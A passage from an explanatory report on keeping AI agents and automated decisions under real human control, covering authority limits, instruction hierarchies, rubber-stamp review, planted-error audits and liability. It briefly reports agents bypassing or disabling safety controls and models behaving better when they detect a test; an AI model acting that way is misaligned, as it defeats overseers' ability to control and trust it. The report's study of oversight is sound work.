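In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent must use the current travel policy and airline information less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare is below a cap. Suppose the cap is £200. The agent may then reserve a suitable flight that costs £120 more and draft a message to the traveller. If the flight costs £195 more, the agent asks first, because the price is close to the cap.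 If it costs £260 more, or the trip is international, the agent may not buy the ticket or change the booking without approval. If the agent cannot get an answer, it releases any reservation. The system keeps its logs for a year.

Software often cannot be certain that a condition holds, so Armesto and Kolb also describe a version in which the agent may act only if the probability that all four conditions hold meets a threshold, which is higher for more serious actions. If each condition is 95% likely to hold and the four are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The agent would then have to ask if the threshold were 90%.

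The limits on an agent's authority have to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. An organisation might let the same person draft one payment and approve another, but not do both for the same payment. If the limits covered only single actions, an agent with permission to draft and to approve could complete a transaction that no employee could complete alone.

Armesto and Kolb have not tested their framework. In our view, its reliability depends mostly on what checks the conditions. Ordinary software can compare a fare with a cap, but if the model itself judges whether a trip carries a visa risk, it is partly deciding the limits of its own authority. For the benefits office, "may request a missing payslip" is a good action to put inside the envelope because a mistaken request does little harm, but "may refuse a claim when the explanation seems weak" is a poor choice.

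### How developers rank instructions inside a model

Developers also train models to give some people's instructions priority over others'. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls this a chain of command. OpenAI's rules rank first, followed by the instructions of the developer that builds a product with the model, and then those of the user. Text in a document or on a web page has no authority by default. If a claimant uploads a letter that contains the words "approve this claim", the model should treat those words as part of the letter, not as an instruction.

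This ranking can conflict with the legal one. In a benefits system, the office or its software supplier would normally write the developer's instructions, and the official would be the user. If the developer's instructions require refusal for every income mismatch, then under this ranking the model should refuse even when the official asks it to grant the claim, although the statute may give the decision to the official. The ranking does not include regulators, so an order to suspend decisions reaches the model only when someone at the office enters it. The office should therefore write into the developer's instructions that the assigned official's decision prevails, and give the official a way to grant the claim without the model.

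Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, ranks instructions less strictly. Under it, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators" (the businesses that deploy Claude), then users, but operators may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Claude should also give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. It may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something unethical, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist a legitimate instruction to stop. For a subordination rule, refusing a task is usually less serious than refusing to stop, because if a system refuses to pay a claim, an official can pay it some other way.

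### Trained behaviour is not a guarantee

These documents describe what developers want their models to do. Training makes that behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. A payment system with a properly working £10,000 limit rejects a larger order whatever the model does.

Judging by users' reports, models seem to be improving but are still not fully reliable. Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions, plans or expected procedures fell from about 31% of the reports to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. They suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, but the share would also fall if other complaints grew.

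In 1.3% of all the reports, users complained that an agent had bypassed or disabled a safety or security control, and 5 of the 17 survey participants who rated this failure had experienced it. None of these figures measures how often a hotel's purchasing agent would fail. But if the agent followed its instructions in 99% of tasks, it would depart from them about five times in a month with 500 tasks. One of those five could be a £40,000 order, which is a good reason to keep the spending limit outside the model.

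The hotel should therefore test the agent on orders like its own before using it, and keep checking the payment records afterwards, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. A new version may also follow instructions less well than the last, so the hotel's contract should name the agent's model version and require the hotel's approval before the provider changes it. Before approving a change, the hotel should repeat its tests of the spending limit, the approval gate and the stop.

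## Checking that human review is real

An approval gate cannot ensure that officials read the claims. An official with eighty refusals to clear may approve them all because the software is usually right, and the gate logs the same approval whether or not the official opened the claims. The office therefore needs other evidence of review.

Governments relied on human review for years without asking for such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills. Their drafters appealed to values such as human dignity but rarely cited research showing that oversight protects those values. Most of the research Green examined suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies required. He also warned that requiring human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to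 adopt. His evidence predates today's AI systems, but more recent findings from workplaces are consistent with it.

### How a power to override turns into routine approval

The simplest cause of superficial review is that reviewers have too many cases. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

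Cigna disputes this account. It said the software only matches codes and involves no AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and leads to automatic payment of 94% of the claims it checks. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone getting care. Cigna said medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, but it did not explain how they could do so in 1.2 seconds. Whether or not the software counts as AI, those doctors were in much the same position as a benefits official who approves refusals in bulk.

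Volume has a similar effect in recruitment. The *Key findings* of *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 ICO report based on evidence from over 30 employers, give the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO explains that the evidence indicated employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

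In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager makes the final click. A process can therefore include real human review and still leave out the rejected candidates, who need it most.

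The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them or study what happened to candidates. But the findings are a reason to distrust what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight at all.

A reviewer with plenty of time may still lack the information to disagree. If the benefits screen shows only "income mismatch: refuse", without the dates of the wages, the official cannot see that the claimant's job ended in March. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes a real case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that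 determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the way the software presented its results made them hard to assess. The advisers also had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Adding an explanation to the screen does not always help reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software's recommendation was wrong, an easily understood explanation made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate.

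Performance targets can discourage reviewers from disagreeing even where nobody forbids it. During Australia's Robodebt scheme, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes similar pressure on Debby Day, a careful medical director who checked recommendations from nurses, not from software. In one file, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led to a wrongful denial. Cigna's monthly dashboard allotted four minutes to a request for approval before treatment, and Day was slower than most of her colleagues. In October 2020, Cigna told her to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk dismissal.

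Day and another former medical director said that denying a request was quicker than approving it, because the nurse had already written the denial. Cigna rejected this, arguing that approving everything would be quickest. It said that it did not tie doctors' pay to denials or speed, and that it did not allow them to rubber-stamp recommendations. But a target for cases per hour penalises reviewers for disagreeing whenever that takes longer, even if managers don't intend it to.

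Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first. The EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system without that design. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to favour the company's interests over fairness.

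### What reviewers miss

Automation bias affects experts too. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. The average bias measured in one workplace may therefore not predict the bias in another well.

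*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes reviewers more or less careful. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. In fact, the researchers had written the suggestions and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules on what to count. An official may likewise notice a misspelt name but miss that the rules exclude a certain kind of income.

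Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more errors than the others. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse. If a benefits office asks for written reasons only when an official disagrees with the software, it should expect fewer overrides, both justified and mistaken. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

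Time was a weak guide to accuracy. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and their total time had almost no raw correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for other factors, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants were more accurate. Even an average review time of ten minutes would therefore not show that reviewers read the file well, though an average of 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to have read it.

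Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public gave their own answer first. In both groups, the rate of switching to wrong advice was below 10%. The experiment did not test the same people without a first answer, so it cannot show how much the order mattered.

### An audit of 3,000 refusals

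Suppose the benefits office has four reviewers, each with 120 hours a month, and its software proposes 3,000 refusals a month. Together the reviewers have 28,800 minutes, or an average of 9.6 minutes per case. But they could spend one minute on each of 2,000 cases and nearly 27 minutes on each of the other 1,000, a pattern like the one the ICO found, and the average would be the same.

Over the month, the office hides 60 test cases among the real ones, each with a refusal it knows is wrong. The reviewers catch 42, a catch rate of 70%. With only 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 57% to 80%.

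The office also needs to know how often the software is wrong. It can have experienced officials decide a random sample of real claims from the file, without seeing the software's recommendation. Suppose they find that 5% of the proposed refusals are wrong, or 150 out of 3,000. At a catch rate of 70%, the reviewers correct about 105 of them, and about 45 people are wrongly refused. Across the confidence interval for the catch rate, that number ranges from about 30 to 64.

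That range still depends on the 5% being exact. If it came from 10 errors in a sample of 200 files, the software's true error rate could be between about 2.7% and 9%. Even so, the office now has an estimate of the error rate after review, 1.5%, which it needed to decide whether prior approval was worthwhile.

### Why the override rate proves little by itself

Many organisations would look first at how often reviewers disagree with the software. That figure combines three things:

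override rate = a × k + (1 − a) × f

Here, a is the share of the software's refusals that are wrong, k is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct refusals that reviewers override. The table assumes f is zero and the software proposes 3,000 refusals.

| Software's error rate | Reviewers' catch rate | Overrides | Override rate | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
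| 1% | 100% | 30 | 1% | 0 |
| 5% | 20% | 30 | 1% | 120 |
| 5% | 70% | 105 | 3.5% | 45 |

The first two offices have the same override rate, but one has an accurate system and perfect reviewers, while the other sends out 120 wrongful refusals a month. An outside audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly treats that rate as a reason to ask questions, since we can't tell from the rate alone whether the officers were careless.

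A high override rate is not reassuring either. Reviewers who overrode 105 refusals at random would correct only about five of the 150 errors and wrongly grant about 100 claims. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges followed one risk assessment tool 70% of the time and that other studies found frequent overrides. Some judges did better than the algorithm, but some overrides may have reflected racial bias.

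Appeals are also a poor measure. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a denial from its bulk process. If the same share of the 45 wrongly refused claimants appealed, the office would hear from about two.

### What to record

For each case, the office should record the recommendation, the information on the reviewer's screen, the documents the reviewer opened, the time spent actively working on the file, and the final decision. The list of opened documents matters because a reviewer who never opened the wage records cannot have checked them. *Counting the Bandages* reports a small experiment with AI models as reviewers. When told the error rate was 3%, though it was actually 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Whenever they looked up a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. People may behave differently, but the result is a good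 reason not to exaggerate the software's accuracy when training reviewers.

Where time allows, the reviewer should enter a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. A reviewer who first decides to grant a claim and then confirms the software's refusal may have learned something from the software or may simply have deferred to it. To find out which, the office should ask for a short reason with every decision, including agreement. If only reviewers who disagreed had to give reasons, disagreeing would take more work than agreeing. The reason should be something another official can check, such as "payslip shows job continued until June", rather than a standard phrase such as "recommendation correct".

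The records should also cover managers. An auditor needs to see the targets, the number of cases waiting each day, and any instructions about overrides. Without these, an auditor would have thought the Polish advisers were merely passive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm the careers of reviewers who work under a throughput target. An office can check this by comparing the appraisals of reviewers who often override with those of reviewers who rarely do.

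### Planting test cases without harming claimants

Planted cases produce more evidence from fewer files than rechecking refusals that reviewers have already confirmed. The office could use rechecking to estimate the remaining errors, but at these rates a random sample of 200 would contain only about three, too few to show what reviewers tend to miss. The EDPS also objects that such sampling happens after the harm, and that people outside the sample get no correction.

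The EDPS suggests a model from security screening called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A benefits office could test its reviewers the same way, using invented claimants or closed files with the identifying details changed. It should not attach a false recommendation to a live claim, because a reviewer who missed the error would refuse a real person's claim.

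Test cases should look like any other case to the reviewer, but the software that sends letters and payments must recognise them and send nothing. The office should check that this works before the first test. It should also keep test cases out of its official statistics and any retraining data. The 60 cases take nearly ten hours of reviewing time a month, which the office should add to the reviewers' 480 hours so that real claimants do not wait longer. It is fair to tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when.

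Some tests should include unusual claims that were correctly refused, to measure how often reviewers override a refusal by mistake. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by granting every claim that looked odd.

*Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, perhaps because the planted ones are easier to spot. Suppose 30 of the 60 planted errors were obvious, such as another person's payslip, and 30 required knowledge of the benefit rules. The reviewers might have caught 28 of the obvious errors and 14 of the others. If nearly all of the software's 150 real errors required knowledge of the rules, reviewers would correct only about 70 of them, not 105. The office should therefore copy its planted errors from mistakes that appeals and rechecks have uncovered.

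People also tend to miss rare things, so too many tests would make reviewers unusually alert. Adding 60 errors over the month raises the share of wrong refusals in the queue only from 5% to about 7%, but reviewers would easily notice them if they were all added in a single day.

### Acting on the results

The office should decide before the audit how many wrongful refusals it will accept. If the limit is 1%, or 30 a month, the reviewers must catch 80% of the errors. Their measured rate of 70% is too low, and although the top of the confidence interval just reaches 80%, the office should have to show that review works, so it should not count that as a pass. The right response depends on why the reviewers missed the other errors.

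| What the audit finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer errors on busy days or late in a shift | Give each reviewer fewer cases |
| Reviewers open the right documents but keep missing the same kind of error | Retrain them with examples of that error, then test again |
| The file does not contain what a reviewer would need to spot the error | Add the information or send the case to someone who can obtain it |
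| Reviewers decide correctly at first, then confirm the software's wrong answer | Look at the reasons, the targets and the managers' instructions |
| Too many wrongful refusals remain after these changes | Withdraw the system for these decisions |

If a careful review takes 15 minutes, the four reviewers can handle only 1,920 of the 3,000 refusals each month, and the office would need seven reviewers to cover them all. Before hiring three more people, the office could halve the caseload of two reviewers for a few months and see whether their catch rate rises. If it doesn't, lack of time was probably not the main problem.

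The office should be slow to judge individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches 10 of 15 tests in a month, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 42% to 85%, so ranking reviewers after one month would mostly reflect luck. It would also give them a reason to look for the tests instead of reading the files.

Retraining has limits too, because no course can teach an official to see wages that are missing from the file. Reviewers also can't make up for a poor system indefinitely. If the software were wrong in 20% of refusals, reviewers would have to catch 95% of the errors to meet the 1% limit, and few of the reviewers in the studies above came close to that. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers try to fix an algorithm's failings by adding a human. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better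 at" and "machines are better at".

The office can withdraw the software for only some claims. If most of the errors concern people who have recently left a job, officials can decide those claims from the file alone and keep using the software for the rest. The EDPS advises treating a system as if it were deciding by itself where reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. This is a sensible default until an audit shows that review is effective.

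### Whether oversight can subordinate automation at all

If Goldenfein is right that oversight cannot subordinate automation to human agency, such audits are pointless. There is a good argument for this claim. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Organisations also automate to save labour, and careful review uses up the labour they hoped to save. In Goldenfein's account, managers use oversight to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. That gives them an obvious reason to provide only enough review to satisfy a regulator.

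Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They concede that oversight fails easily, and that bad design can leave overseers responsible for harm they can't prevent. But they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which it can do in three ways. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The third is by far the hardest, and the one people most often failed to achieve in the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. The benefits office's reviewers may not achieve it either, but they still save 105 people a month from a wrongful refusal.

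Gaube and colleagues also divide control among several roles. In their framework, reviewers correct single outputs, developers watch for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance officers can require changes. If an analyst notices that the software keeps counting wages from jobs that have ended, the office can correct the rule for every future claimant. People can therefore control the system even if an official with eighty files to review in a day stops paying attention.

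Evidence on whether better design improves review is mixed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether creditors had met the legal requirements for winning a case that the defendant had not answered. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by over 25% compared with people working unaided. This comparison gives little evidence of how well reviewers would catch the assistant's own mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested that more directly, in three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy, which could make them worse reviewers in practice.

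We think the reply shows that "cannot" is too strong, because reviewers do correct some errors and an organisation can measure how many. But it does not show that organisations will give reviewers the time, information and independence they need, and the cases of Cigna, Poland and Robodebt suggest that many will not unless someone makes them. Green's proposal addresses this by putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. A benefits office could gather that evidence before launch by running its software on closed claims, planting errors among the results and publishing the share that its reviewers caught.

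## Who is liable when someone follows or rejects AI advice

Even careful reviewers miss some errors. In the benefits office's audit, about 45 people a month still received a wrongful refusal. An injured person cannot sue the AI system, only the person who acted on the output, the organisation that deployed the system or the company that supplied it. Much of the guidance and most of the experiments on this question concern medicine, so the main example here is a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans.

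### A radiologist in four cases

Where no contract settles who pays, the usual claim is in negligence, the law on harm caused by carelessness. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out what a claimant must establish in English law:

- the defendant owed a duty of care;
- the defendant breached that duty by failing to meet the required standard;
- the breach caused the loss;
- the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

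Suppose a patient arrives at hospital with sudden weakness on one side of her body. Her doctors suspect a clot in the brain and want to give her a drug that dissolves clots, but the drug would be very dangerous if her brain were bleeding. An AI system examines the CT scan and reports whether it finds bleeding. The radiologist then decides what the scan shows.

| AI output | Radiologist | What happens | Is the radiologist liable? |
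|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flags a bleed | Agrees | The patient does not get the drug | Normally not, because the decision does no harm |
| Correctly flags a bleed | Disagrees | The drug causes brain damage | Only if dismissing the flag was careless |
| Wrongly reports no bleed | Agrees | The drug causes brain damage | Only if relying on the output was careless |
| Wrongly reports no bleed | Disagrees | The patient does not get the drug | Normally not, because the decision does no harm |

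The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not they use AI, so disputes are mostly about whether they breached it. Under the English test, from *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did, provided that opinion withstands logical analysis.

A correct flag does not by itself prove that the radiologist was careless. If the bleed was a faint smudge that many competent radiologists would have dismissed, rejecting the flag may have been reasonable. But the flag showed where to look, which makes the mistake harder to excuse than the same mistake without AI.

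A radiologist who agrees with a wrong AI output has a weak defence if they never opened the scan. If they examined the scan properly, knew the system's limits and had good reason to trust the system, they may not have breached their duty of care. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out that the claim against the doctor then fails, and the patient may have to consider a claim against the developer or supplier.

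Even a careless radiologist is not liable if the mistake made no difference. The patient must show that she would probably have avoided the damage if the radiologist had taken proper care. If 60 of every 100 patients with her type of bleed suffer the same damage even without the drug, she will normally lose.

### English law on using AI and on not using it

There is no case law yet on how these principles apply to AI tools in clinical care, according to guidance from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England. That may soon change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

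For now, the fullest guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind any court (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026), though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects it to be persuasive. The statement does not cover data protection or public authorities' use of AI (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*), so it does not settle what the benefits office owes a claimant.

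Under the statement, reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and courts will need expert evidence of what a competent professional would have done. Professionals should check that a system suits the task and understand it well enough to explain it in broad terms. Those who fail to oversee its outputs are "likely to be found negligent", according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

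A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the statement's three examples:

- a radiologist who does without a system that is extremely effective at identifying tumours and available at reasonable cost;
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could check;
- a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

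A radiologist could therefore be negligent for not using the software or for following it too readily. These duties are compatible because both depend on what competent radiologists do, which changes over time. As long as many good hospitals work without the tool, a radiologist who does the same is supported by a responsible body of opinion. Once nearly all hospitals use it, the rest will need a reason that withstands logical analysis, such as the tool's poor accuracy on their own patients. A&O Shearman thinks liability is likely only where the choice of tool could have made a major difference to the outcome.

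Records also affect the outcome of a case. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a court may judge the patient's evidence generously and the professional's critically if the professional should have recorded why they trusted an output but did not. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to document their reasons for both following and overriding AI, and to record which version of a tool they used. With the same version and the stored scan, an expert may be able to rerun the system and see what it would have shown if staff had used it properly.

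### What mock jurors think

In the United States, lay juries usually decide the malpractice cases that reach trial, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an early experiment of this kind, based on answers that 1,356 US adults gave in March 2020. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

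In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, not juries. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

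| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose was rated 1.22 points lower when the AI had recommended a non-standard dose than when it had recommended the standard one, although the treatment and the harm were the same. Following standard practice therefore only partly protected a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice. By 2023 the gap among US adults had fallen to 0.42 points, but one repetition cannot establish whether attitudes had changed. German physicians were more lenient overall, and the AI's advice clearly affected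 their ratings only when the doctor gave the non-standard dose.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked participants whether a radiologist who had missed an abnormality met the duty of care. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 participants and cancer for another 682. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the patient or family suing.

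| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged the brain bleed, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist rose by nearly 17 percentage points. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, this didn't significantly help the radiologist unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed something. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed the disadvantage of disagreeing with it in the bleed case, but made much less difference in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists,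 study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people often think AI "gets everything perfect" and are more sympathetic to the radiologist once they know it doesn't.

The group's next study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied when the radiologist read the scan. The 282 participants read that an AI system had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had found none. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result; in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

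The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Reading the scan first may also guard against automation bias, but a hospital could add a five-second first look mainly to improve its position in court. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that two readings take longer, so hospitals must weigh time against legal risk. AJMC also reports that no one yet knows whether a second reading helps the radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

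### The pressure to agree

A hospital's rules may give the radiologist the final decision, but the software keeps a record of its advice. If the radiologist rejects a real alarm, the patient's lawyer can show that the software gave the right answer. As Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." When the radiologist rejects a false alarm, the patient gets the right treatment and nobody sues.

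Radiologists can harm patients by confirming an AI's flags just to avoid being sued. If half the flags are false alarms, a radiologist who confirms every flag will report one false bleed for each real one. Some of the patients wrongly reported as bleeding will have a clot and miss the drug they need. They could also sue, but their lawyers would have to argue that the radiologist should have overruled a warning.

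A benefits official who grants a claim against the software's advice leaves a similar record. If the claimant later proves ineligible, the official has to explain the override, while an official who wrongly agreed with a refusal may never learn of the mistake. A subordination rule can let someone overrule the AI without removing the personal risk of doing so.

The experiments cannot measure how much this risk affects real doctors. Participants read a short description of one case, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Many claims also settle before reaching a jury, and in England a judge decides clinical negligence claims.

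Every scenario also ends in harm, so the results cannot show how often disagreeing with AI leads to a lawsuit. Suppose that, for one kind of flag, agreeing with the AI harms 10 patients in 1,000 and disagreeing harms 5, and all of them sue. If jurors find against the radiologist in 50% of cases where the radiologist agreed and 73% where the radiologist disagreed, agreeing leads to 5 successful claims and disagreeing to fewer than 4. A radiologist who is right often enough can therefore face fewer successful claims by disagreeing, even if jurors judge each mistake more harshly.

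### When the organisation has to pay

NHS Resolution considers claims against the treating NHS organisation far more likely than claims against an AI developer. A hospital is vicariously liable for its staff, which means it must pay for their negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. Vicarious liability does not help a patient if a radiologist reasonably relied on a wrong output, because no employee was negligent. The hospital also cannot be vicariously liable for the AI system, because the system is not a person.

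English law partly fills this gap with non-delegable duties, which an organisation still owes when it gives the work to someone else. In the UK statement's example, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it took on. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps. It could then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute, or rely on an indemnity in its contract. The trust's liability is less certain if the developer was careful too, because a non-delegable duty usually requires only that whoever does the work takes reasonable care.

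Most companies do not owe their customers such broad duties, but they can be liable for what their chatbots tell people. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that he could book immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

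Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

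The decision does not bind other courts. Legal Futures notes that there is no English legal authority yet on whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf. According to the UK statement, companies are likely to be liable if they present a chatbot as communicating for them. A clear warning that nobody reviews the answers may reduce the risk of liability.

California has barred a similar defence since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The statute does not create a new kind of claim, so the injured person must still prove negligence or another legal wrong. Defendants remain free to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

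Suppose an AI agent at a California clinic cancels the wrong patient's prescription. The clinic cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that the patient would have fallen ill anyway, that no reasonable clinic could have foreseen the error, or that the pharmacist should have noticed it.

Developers could use the foreseeability argument to bring back much of what the statute excludes. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) discusses developers who may claim that they could not foresee a harm because it came about in a new or complex way. When a system is unpredictable, that claim may rest on the same facts as "the AI did it by itself". Courts can limit this problem by asking whether the developer could foresee the general kind of harm, such as a patient going without medicine, rather than the exact sequence of errors.

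English law has no equivalent statute, but the UK statement compares an autonomous AI with a child. Mandagere explains that a child's limited autonomy usually does not break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm, so the adult can still be liable.

Comparative fault matters most to reviewers. If a jury finds the clinic 70% at fault and the developer 30%, the developer normally pays only 30% of the damages for pain and suffering. A developer therefore has good reason to argue that the clinic's staff should have caught the error.

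### When the supplier has to pay

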